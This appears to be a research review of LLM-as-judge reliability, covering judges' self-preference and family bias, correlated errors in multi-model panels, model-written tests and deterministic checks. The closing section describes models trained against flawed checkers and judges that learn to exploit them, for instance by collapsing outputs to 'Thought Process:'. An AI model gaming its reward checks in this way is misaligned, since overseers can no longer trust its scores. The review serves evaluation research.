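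HealthBench has no program that determines the correct verdicts, so the reference is a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family. Six of the 12 self-preference ratios were significantly above 1, and four were significantly below it. After each judge's general leniency was subtracted, GPT-5's scores for its own outputs were 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B's were 10.9 points too high. Self-preference was stronger on rubric items about communication and emergency referrals than on items about accuracy. On IFEval, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they graded rubric items.

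### One medical answer and eight judges

Another way to control for quality is to show the same answer to different judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took 620 questions that practising doctors had submitted to a medical search platform and had eight models answer all of them. The models were two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

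rank bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the answer's own author)

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 2. An answer's quality doesn't by itself raise this figure, because every judge ranks the same text.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the average arises because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes others down, so the other seven judges' self-preference also lowers each answer's rank. If all the judges behaved alike, moving their own answers up by 1.07 places would produce a measured bias of 1.22.

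The study also shows that simpler measures can mislead. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above the others in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, and its rank bias was 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, but it still favoured its answers relative to the other judges, who ranked them even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, which could happen if it scored all answers strictly.

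The preference was almost the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges ranked a sample of answers without grading criteria. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, for simulated conversations with patients. The study shows that the judges disagree with each other, each in its own favour, but it does not show which of them is closer to a doctor's opinion because the physicians' review of the answers is incomplete.

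### Judges from the same family

Using a different model as the judge may not prevent favouritism if both models come from the same company. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models, using judges that never graded their own answers. For each of 194 prompts, the judges compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

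Awuni and colleagues test for favouritism by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. Comparing one judge's support for different families mostly measures answer quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. In that comparison, the Qwen judge supported Qwen 16.0 percentage points more than the other families, while the Yi judge supported Yi 0.4 points less. Support in the table is the average share of the vote, with ties counting as half.

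| Family of the answers | Support from same-family judge | Average support from other judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The lifts are calculated from unrounded figures. All four are statistically significant, and the Yi judge favours its family as much as the Qwen judge does. Two people labelled some of the pairs without knowing which models had written them. Adding their verdicts to the analysis as a measure of quality didn't shrink the effect, although they agreed on only 66.5% of those pairs.

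The true family preference may be larger than the measured lifts. Swapping the answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and the researchers counted those comparisons as ties, which removes any family preference in them. Among the remaining comparisons, the average lift was 21 points instead of 6.7. That subset isn't representative, however, because it contains many more verdicts from the steadier judges.

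Pombal et al. and Ansari et al. also report that judges favour outputs from models in their own family. In the medical study, this preference was 1.27 places, almost the same as for a judge's own answers. But this figure includes the judge's own answers as well as the related model's, so it can't show how much the related model gained.

### Models trained on the judge's answers

A judge can also be related to a generator through training data. Developers often train small models on answers written by a larger one, and the same large model may later judge the small models' answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models related to them in this way. Copies of the same small model were each trained on answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B had written to 30,000 prompts. The three large models then compared the trained copies' answers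 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

The score is based on the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate with both teachers. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50% and the excess is 10/50, or 20%. The score is the average of the two students' excesses.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. The large scores all involve Gemini, which suggests that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it can't show which one is biased, and two judges with the same bias would score zero.

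For GPT-4o and Gemini, the effect weakened as the link between the judge and the training data became more distant:

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

The score also depended on how the student learned. It was 5.2% when the large models only chose between pairs of the student's answers during training, and −2.7% when the student saw four of the large models' answers as examples in its prompt. Training on the judge's own wording seems to cause most of the effect. Mixing in other data reduced the effect in proportion, but the researchers found no safe threshold. Someone choosing a judge can't check for such a link without access to the training data.

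### Machine-written and human text

If judges like text that resembles their own, they may prefer machine-written text in general to text by people. The evidence for this is mixed. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reports that language models favour machine-written product descriptions and paper abstracts. In the same study, people choosing without knowing the author picked GPT-4's product description over the human one in 59 of 197 choices, so a model that prefers the machine's version disagrees with most of the human choices. But people picked GPT-4's abstract in 167 of 255 choices, so a model's preference for machine-written abstracts could be a judgement that most readers share.

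*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no such bias when judges rated how relevant documents were to a search. The judges didn't rate human-written documents as more relevant after a model had rewritten them. Relevance depends mainly on what a document is about, which rewriting should leave unchanged, so a preference for model-written prose would have little effect on the ratings. The same judges might still prefer the rewritten versions if asked which was better written.

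### No preference, or the opposite

The clearest null result comes from Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026). In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, they gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as characters and settings, and had each model choose 20 of them, 30 times. The models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made each one. Because the sentences were pre-written, the selections didn't reflect any model's prose style. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

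After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Without these controls, some models appeared to favour themselves strongly. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others', but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly.

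Individual judges can be biased even when the average effect is near zero. An alternative analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant average effect, but the effect differed greatly between judges, so some may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as judges and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored the models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a ten-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with other models' answers that had scored within 0.25 points of them. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer whichever of the two was shown first, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often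 it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

A score near zero here can also mean that the content of the answers barely affects a judge's choice. Llama-3.2-3B chose its own answer in both orders in 0.7% of pairs and other models' answers just as rarely, probably because it nearly always chose by position.

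The two studies measure different things, so this split doesn't necessarily contradict the medical study, where all eight judges favoured themselves. Yang and colleagues treat answers as equal if GPT-5 and Gemini score them about equally. For example, if most other judges find Claude's answers too short and Claude agrees, their method counts this as Claude being biased against itself. The method Ansari and colleagues use counts it as no bias, because it checks only whether Claude rates its own answer higher than other judges rate the same answer. Conversely, a model whose style appeals to every judge could look self-preferring under the first method and neutral under the second.

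The other disagreements have similar explanations. Judges show the most self-preference when they compare whole texts without a clear standard. They show less when a question has a definite answer, and none on average when Chae and colleagues remove the prose. Studies also differ in which errors they count as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues subtract every vote that the judge would also give to another model's inferior answer, whereas Pombal's ratio includes mistakes that a judge makes because it misunderstands a problem in the same way twice.

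### Familiar text, recognition and labels

One proposed cause is familiarity, since a judge tends to assign higher probabilities to the tokens in a related model's text. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the typical token in a same-family answer had a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. Adding this difference to their statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because a judge could find an answer both predictable and good for the same reason. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes how predictable the text is without changing its quality. In Pombal and colleagues' data, self-preference was associated with the length of the output and the judge's ability to recognise it, but less with how predictable it was.

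Panickssery and colleagues think judges favour their own text because they recognise it, and their experiments link recognition to preference. But judges can favour related text without being able to identify it. When Li and colleagues asked the three teachers to pick out their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain distinctive features. Rewriting the answers to remove the teacher's style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the teacher's formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change cut the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The judges seem to respond to style directly, without identifying the author.

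Telling a judge that a text is its own can lead it to favour that text. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Half the labels were false. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by an average of 0.43 points out of seven, and the true source had no significant effect. Six judges both raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. In a repeat of the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of ten but lowered scores for feasibility.

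Ansari and colleagues found the opposite when they revealed the models' real names. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A name is a different kind of label because a model may not recognise "GPT-5.6 Sol" as itself, and may have learned that some names have better reputations than others. The effect can also depend on the text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a Claude judge rated one text 0.77 higher when the label attributed it to a rival.

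Hiding the names is therefore sensible, but it leaves most of the preference in place. Hiding them matters more when a model revises its own drafts, because the prompt often identifies the text as the judge's own.

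## Whether a panel of different models restores independence

A common remedy for one judge's biases is to combine verdicts from judges made by different companies. This cancels only the errors that the judges don't share, however many vote. In two tests from 2026, panels of nine and 32 models were equivalent to only about two independent judges at telling right from wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

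The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 analysed majority votes between two options, one of them correct. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right and that the voters' errors are independent. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For example, if independent judges are each right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right 78% of the time and a panel of nine 90%. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

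Voters can make dependent errors without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common causes, such as shared evidence or concepts, are enough to correlate their votes. For LLM judges, a common cause could be similar training data or a persuasive mistake in the answer they all read.

Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on 90% of items, but only 30% of the time on the other 10%, which contain persuasive mistakes. One judge is right on 75% of all items. Nine judges whose errors are independent on each item are right on 89%, and adding more judges raises that only to about 90%. On the persuasive items, the nine-judge panel is right only 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a single judge.

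The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. If a judge that is right 95% of the time votes with two that are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 82% of the time.

### More runs or more judges

Running one judge many times and adding different judges remove different errors. Suppose a judge's error in scoring an answer has three parts: one that all judges share, one that is particular to this judge, and one that varies from run to run. If their variances are *S*, *O* and *N*, and the parts are unrelated, averaging *R* runs from each of *k* judges leaves an error variance of

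S + O/k + N/(kR)

If *S* and *O* are 4 and *N* is 2, one run of one judge has an error variance of 10. Averaging a hundred runs of that judge reduces the variance only to about 8, because the judge's own bias is the same in every run. Averaging one run from each of ten judges reduces it to 4.6, but no panel can reduce it below 4.

Majority voting over repeated runs can increase the effect of a bias. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on an item in 60% of runs, the majority of 11 runs will be wrong 75% of the time.

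### The effective number of judges

The same reasoning gives a way to count how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *k* judges' errors have equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of one judge. With *n* independent judges it would be 1/*n* times that of one judge. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

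n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten people from one household provides less information than interviewing ten strangers. Kohli applied it to the panel of nine judges described earlier, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391:

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so no panel with this correlation can be worth more than about 2.6 judges.

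| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.391, going from five judges to 32 adds the equivalent of less than half an independent vote. Halving the correlation would help a panel of nine far more than adding any number of judges.

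The effective number of judges measures only independence. Nine coin flips would count as nine effective judges, so we also need to look at a panel's accuracy.

### Nine judges on four tasks

Kohli tested the panel on 1,000 items from each of four tasks. Two of them, MNLI and SNLI, are the sentence-pair task described earlier, with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two explanations better explains what happened between two events. Each item in these three tasks has 100 human labels, and the most common label counts as correct. In RewardBench, the judge chooses the better of two answers to a request.

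Kohli simulated votes to find out how accurate the panel would be if its judges' errors were independent. The simulation kept each judge's error rates for each correct label and for three levels of human disagreement, but drew the nine votes separately.

| Task | Effective judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
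| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 points short of the prediction, and the best single judge beat it on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, MNLI, the panel led by 0.2 points, which is within the noise.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

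Changing the prompt or the temperature hardly affected the effective number on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason before answering reduced it from 2.18 to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number to 1.93, so using one judge per company didn't restore independence either.

Weighting the votes made little difference. One method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without knowing the correct answers, and another gives more weight to judges that were accurate on other items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual and predicted accuracy on any task. A third method uses the correlations to give less weight to redundant judges. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

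### Ambiguous items and human panels

People disagree on many items in these tasks. If 45 people choose one label and 40 another, a panel that picks the second hasn't made much of a mistake. Part of the 22-point shortfall on MNLI may therefore be impossible for any panel to make up.

However, Kohli's shuffling test, described earlier, showed that human disagreement explains little of the dependence. Even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges. RewardBench had the lowest figure of the four tasks in the main results, although each of its items has a definite answer.

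People's errors aren't fully independent on these items either. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the task. This implies an average error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same three tasks.

This comparison probably overstates how independent human panels are. Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels at random from an item's pool of 100, but ten colleagues with the same training might share more mistakes than ten random labels do. Kohli also used the pool to define the correct answer, so a mistake that most models make counts as a shared error, but one that most people make counts as correct.

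### The best judge or a typical one

A panel is useful to someone who has no labelled items and doesn't know which judge to trust. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average accuracy of 67.5%. Picking the best judge instead requires labelled items, and the best judge can change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but it scored 68.3% on MNLI, well below the panel.

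Panels became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) tested a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, against GPT-4. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The panel agreed more closely with human graders than GPT-4 did and cost less than a seventh as much.

Verga and colleagues report results for each member of their panel, so Kohli isn't quite right to reconcile the two studies by saying that Verga's team compared the panel with the average judge. On two of three question sets, the panel's agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was slightly higher than its best member's (0.763 against 0.749 and 0.906 against 0.902), and on the third it was slightly lower (0.867 against 0.873). The panel's ranking of models also correlated more closely with Chatbot Arena's than any member's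 did, at 0.917 compared with 0.883 for the two best members.

The panel's margin over GPT-4 was larger, but it depended partly on the prompt. On the first question set, GPT-4's kappa was 0.627, apparently because it judged the answers against its own knowledge instead of just comparing them with the reference. A prompt telling it not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725, still below the panel's.

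Panels can also reduce self-preference in judging. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced it on IFEval's instructions but did not eliminate it.

### Thirty-two newer judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the three tasks with human labels using 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By the formula above, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23, about the same as Kohli's nine judges, despite the newer models and much larger panel.

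Li and colleagues argue that this count discards useful information because it treats every departure from the most common human label as the same error. They therefore calculated two other numbers to compare the panel with labels drawn at random from people.

For the first of these, they asked how many random human labels would match people's opinions as closely as the panel's votes do. Suppose people's labels for an item split 60%, 30% and 10%, and all 32 judges choose the most popular label. The squared difference between the judges' shares and people's shares is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The expected squared difference is 0.54 for one random person's label and 0.54/*m* for the labels of *m* random people. On this item, the 32 judges are therefore equivalent to about 2.1 people (0.54/0.26).

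The other number measures diversity, meaning how many different patterns there are in the judges' departures from people's opinions.

| What the number measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of right-or-wrong errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Closeness to the split in people's opinions | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Diversity of the departures | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

A panel could thus count as two judges or six, depending on the purpose. The top row is relevant to getting a correct verdict, and the middle row to estimating how divided people are. The bottom row is harder to use, because diverse errors don't necessarily cancel. For example, on items where people are evenly split, four judges could form two pairs whose members always agree or two pairs whose members always disagree. The diversity measure can be the same in both cases, but the errors cancel exactly only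 when the members disagree.

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. Li and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number would raise the values in the middle row only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66. Averaging all 32 judges left 34% to 44% of the variance of a typical judge's departures. It would have left 3% if the departures had been uncorrelated.

### Choosing the members

A smaller panel of good judges did better than the full 32:

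| Task | Average judge | Best judge | All 32 judges | Five most accurate judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| SNLI | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| AlphaNLI | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 93.8% |

The best single judge beat the full panel on two of the three tasks, in line with Kohli's results. But a panel of the five most accurate judges beat the best single judge on all three, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. This weakens the claim that voting adds nothing to the best judge, although the researchers chose the five judges using the same items they scored them on.

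Li and colleagues then looked for panels that were both more accurate and more diverse than the most accurate five or seven judges. They added a fourth set of items, online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They found such panels for all four sets and both panel sizes by replacing at most two judges, which raised diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

The replacements were often weak judges. On SNLI, the search removed Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, ranked first and fourth in accuracy, and added Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, ranked 30th and last. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.25 points and its diversity by 56%. The removed models were accurate but mostly made the same mistakes as the other members.

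The accuracy gains are weak evidence because luck could easily produce them. They range from 0.1 to 1.1 points, or about 1 to 11 items in 1,000, and the search chose among thousands of panels using the same items that it used to measure the gains. The diversity gains are probably too large to be luck alone, but a user would still need labelled items to find the right swap and a separate set to test the new panel.

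Changing the voting rule can help if the judges' shared bias has a known direction. AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, found that majority voting helped only marginally when judges were too lenient. If five of 14 judges spot an invalid answer, the majority still passes it. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, rejecting an answer if at least four of the 14 judges objected cut the maximum error to 2.8%. Correcting for each judge's measured bias cut it to 1.2%, but took about 200 hours of human labelling. Neither method can catch an error that no judge notices.

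*RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, shows that one corrupted judge can distort a panel's result without limit under standard polling. It proposes a more robust way to combine the scores, which protects the panel from an outlier but not from a mistake that most members make.

### When agreement can't be trusted

Many systems send an item to a person or a stronger model only when the judges disagree. This misses precisely the errors that all the judges share. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, propose testing a panel for shared errors before relying on its agreement. Their method applies to judges that accept or reject factual claims from memory:

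1. Give the panel a set of claims known to be false and record which ones each judge accepts.
2. Calculate the average correlation between the judges' mistakes.
3. Compare how often all the judges accept the same false claim with how often they would if their errors were independent. If three judges each accept 20% of false claims, independence predicts that all three accept 0.8%. If they actually accept 4%, the ratio is 5.
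4. Flag the panel if the correlation is above 0.15, the ratio is above 1.5 and the excess is statistically significant.
5. If the panel is flagged, give the same judges a trusted reference for every claim that the majority accepts, and have them vote again. Rejected claims stay rejected.

In the main tests, three small open-weight models judged altered claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. When the alteration was a wrong number, the majority accepted 42.7% of the false claims. Checking only the claims on which the judges disagreed still left 20.1% accepted, because all three judges had accepted those. Rechecking every accepted claim reduced the figure to zero and took about half as many model calls as giving the judges references for every claim.

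This saving leaves some errors in place, because the method never rechecks rejections and the panel had wrongly rejected about 42% of the true claims. Giving the judges references for every claim would have corrected all of those wrong rejections.

The perfect result also depended on references that directly contradicted the altered claims. When judges checked scientific claims against passages from a simple search program, false acceptances fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to around 30%. References also don't expose every kind of error. Judges with references for every claim accepted 13.8% of false claims that contradicted themselves, while the panel without references accepted 1.3%.

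All the improvement comes from the references. In every flagged test, the method made the same decisions as rechecking all accepted claims would, so the diagnostic only helps determine whether rechecking is worthwhile. It did this well for the self-contradictory claims, where it never flagged the panel. Skipping the rechecks there avoided reference lookups for about 28% of claims and raised the false acceptance rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

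Zhou and Lin don't claim that an unflagged panel is safe. The self-contradictory claims were an artificial control, and both the small judges and a panel of larger ones failed the test every time on scientific claims. An all-clear can also stop being valid when the type of claim changes. When they replaced the self-contradictory claims with wrong numbers but kept the earlier all-clear, the panel accepted 42.9% of the false claims.

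## Whether deterministic checks should replace judges

Judges change some of their verdicts when they run again, and they share errors with the models they grade. This suggests an argument for using programs instead:

1. A grader should give the same verdict whenever it grades the same text.
2. LLM judges don't always do so.
3. A grader's errors should be independent of the generator's.
4. LLM judges' errors aren't.
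5. Deterministic checks are both repeatable and independent.
6. Deterministic checks should therefore replace judges wherever possible.

The argument for replacing judges with deterministic checks leaves out validity. A word count of a condolence letter is reproducible and independent of the model that wrote the letter, but it can't show whether the letter is kind. The argument can therefore apply only where a program can measure the quality in question about as well as a judge can. Even there, it depends on how far judges fall short of reproducibility and independence, and on whether checks meet both standards.

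### The claim that judging is circular

A stronger version of the argument is that using one model to grade another is inherently circular, however accurate the grader is. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe an AI agent that queries a "risk expert" tool about a task and gets the answer "High risk". The tool is another language model, but the agent's software stores its answer alongside database query results, as if someone had observed the risk. They call it semantic laundering when a guess is treated as a fact merely because it came through a trusted channel.

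To prevent it, they divide tools into three classes:

- Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world.
- Computations, such as sorting, transform observations by fixed rules.
- Generators, such as language models, produce new claims.

A system may treat the output of an observer or a computation as an observation, but never the output of a generator.

Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem concerns systems that ignore these classes. It assumes that such a system treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets claims from language models affect which claims it asserts. The system counts one model's endorsement of another's claim as evidence, so it uses claims from language models to justify other claims from language models. They conclude that LLM judging is unsound in such a system, and that neither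 a better judge nor calibration would help, because even an ideal model produces claims instead of observations.

The circularity follows from the assumptions, and the paper presents it as a result about system design that needs no experiments. But a language model judge's verdict can still be useful evidence, depending on how much more often the judge passes right answers than wrong ones, which people can measure. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a judge passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of the answers that pass are right, compared with 50% of all the answers.

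The opposing view is that a judge that makes errors is still useful if those errors are known. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes this approach. Its estimate of a model's score accounts for how often the judge passes good and bad outputs, and allows those rates to differ between groups of outputs.

### How close a judge can come to the two standards

How repeatable a judge's verdicts are depends largely on how much time and money its users can spend. An open-weight judge in a deterministic mode can give the same verdict every time, although it runs more slowly. Users of a commercial judge can average several runs, but neither method corrects systematic errors.

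A judge can be partly independent of the generator. If each is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors have the 0.46 correlation that Chen measured on easier benchmarks, the judge would miss about half of the generator's mistakes, compared with a tenth if it were fully independent. A judge that catches half of the mistakes is much worse than an independent one but still useful. A reference answer can reduce the dependence because it gives the judge information that the generator didn't have.

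### Tests written by language models

A deterministic check runs without a language model, but a language model may have written it. Romanchuk and Bondar classify a programming test as a computation, but if a model wrote the expected result, the test only compares one model's answer with another's.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured what happens when the same model writes a program and then its tests. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve problems from three sets of Python tasks. For each task, they kept the faulty program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's own tests. The model then wrote new tests, either by continuing the conversation in which it had produced the faulty program or by starting a new conversation with only the task description.

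Tests that the models wrote from the task description and the code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught about 25%. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests didn't close it. When the researchers made the descriptions vaguer, tests based on those descriptions alone still caught 11 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests based on the original descriptions and the code.

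The difference probably comes from the tests' expected results rather than from how much of the program they ran, because they executed more than 95% of its lines in both cases. Suppose a task asks for the median of a list, and a faulty program returns 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, where the right answer is 2.5. A model that has just written this program may write a test that expects 2, which accepts the wrong result even though its input exposes the fault. Konstantinou and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which tests written from the description alone caught the most faults, although they often used fewer inputs on which the faulty and correct programs differed.

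Both rates are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that were hard to find. The study doesn't show how much independence a new conversation restores, since a model may misread the description in the same way twice. Measuring that would require a comparison with tests from a different model or a person.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports a similar limit. Model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the models received both a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that would expose the faults.

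*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined which cases model-written tests leave out. Four models wrote 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. On average, the tests covered more than 93% of the relevant true-or-false inputs, but only 39% of empty inputs, 35% of missing ("null") ones and 24% of negative ones. The tests rarely checked what a function does after an error. Many of the same gaps appeared in tests for simple functions.

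If a model fails to handle empty lists in its programs and also leaves them out of its tests, the tests will miss the resulting bugs. Shi and colleagues didn't measure this, because they tested existing functions rather than programs written by the same models. They point out that human programmers also tend to concentrate on ordinary inputs, so a person's tests might miss many of the same cases.

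*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. Models' errors also resembled each other, while people's varied widely. Model-written tests may therefore be fairly good at catching typical model mistakes, even if a model is bad at catching a mistake it has just made. If so, model-written test suites would be least reliable for comparing models with people.

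Comparisons of test quality can miss these problems. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by models and humans for real Python bugs ran nearly the same share of the code, but the models' tests were unlikely to target the faulty part unless the models had information about the bug.

Model-written tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi describe an attempt to use a language model to repair test suites that had let wrong programs pass. The new tests rejected the known correct solution 61.9% of the time.

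Running each new test on a known correct solution would expose this fault. More generally, data from outside the model can partly make up for the lack of independence in checks written by the model. Mahesh and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write rules for predicting which company founders would succeed, such as whether a founder had attended a top-50 university and had sold a company or taken one public. A program then tested each rule on 4,500 founders whose outcomes were known. It kept a rule only if it applied to between 1% and 50% of the founders and those founders had succeeded significantly more often than average. In the first round, 63% of the 30 rules passed.

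The rules also replaced many judgements. Having a model apply 30 rules to 4,500 founders would take 135,000 answers, any of which might change on another run, whereas writing the rules took one request per round. A program could apply the rules because the founders' histories were already structured records. It can look up a founder's previous companies in a table, but finding them in a free-form biography may require a language model.

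### When a generator trains against a check

A check can also lose its independence during training. If developers reward a generator for passing the check, training reinforces any output that passes, as with the model that learned to list labels instead of inferring a rule. Suppose a check accepts any answer that contains a certain word, and 1% of a model's wrong answers contain it. After training, the share might be 60%. The check's code hasn't changed, but it now rejects only 40% of the model's wrong answers instead of 99%.

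Egashira and colleagues deliberately created this situation with arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with an accurate checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead also accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy was 64.3%. The model didn't learn to exploit a flaw that gave the reward only half the time.

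To exploit a gap, a model must first produce an answer that triggers it by chance, and that answer must then earn more reward than the alternatives. Some gaps therefore do little harm. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak programming tests inflated the training reward, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and over 800 training steps wrong programs didn't become more likely to pass.

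Models can also learn to avoid a check's wrong rejections. One model began answering in Chinese when it was trained against a checker that wrongly rejected answers in English.

LLM judges are no safer to train against. When one model trained against a judge that tended to accept the opening words of a reasoned answer, 94% of its outputs became just "Thought Process:". For either kind of grader, the usual precaution is to evaluate the model with something it didn't train against. The model in *AM-Thinking-v1*, for example, trained against IFEval's own checker, so a high IFEval score is weaker evidence that it follows instructions in general.

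### Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

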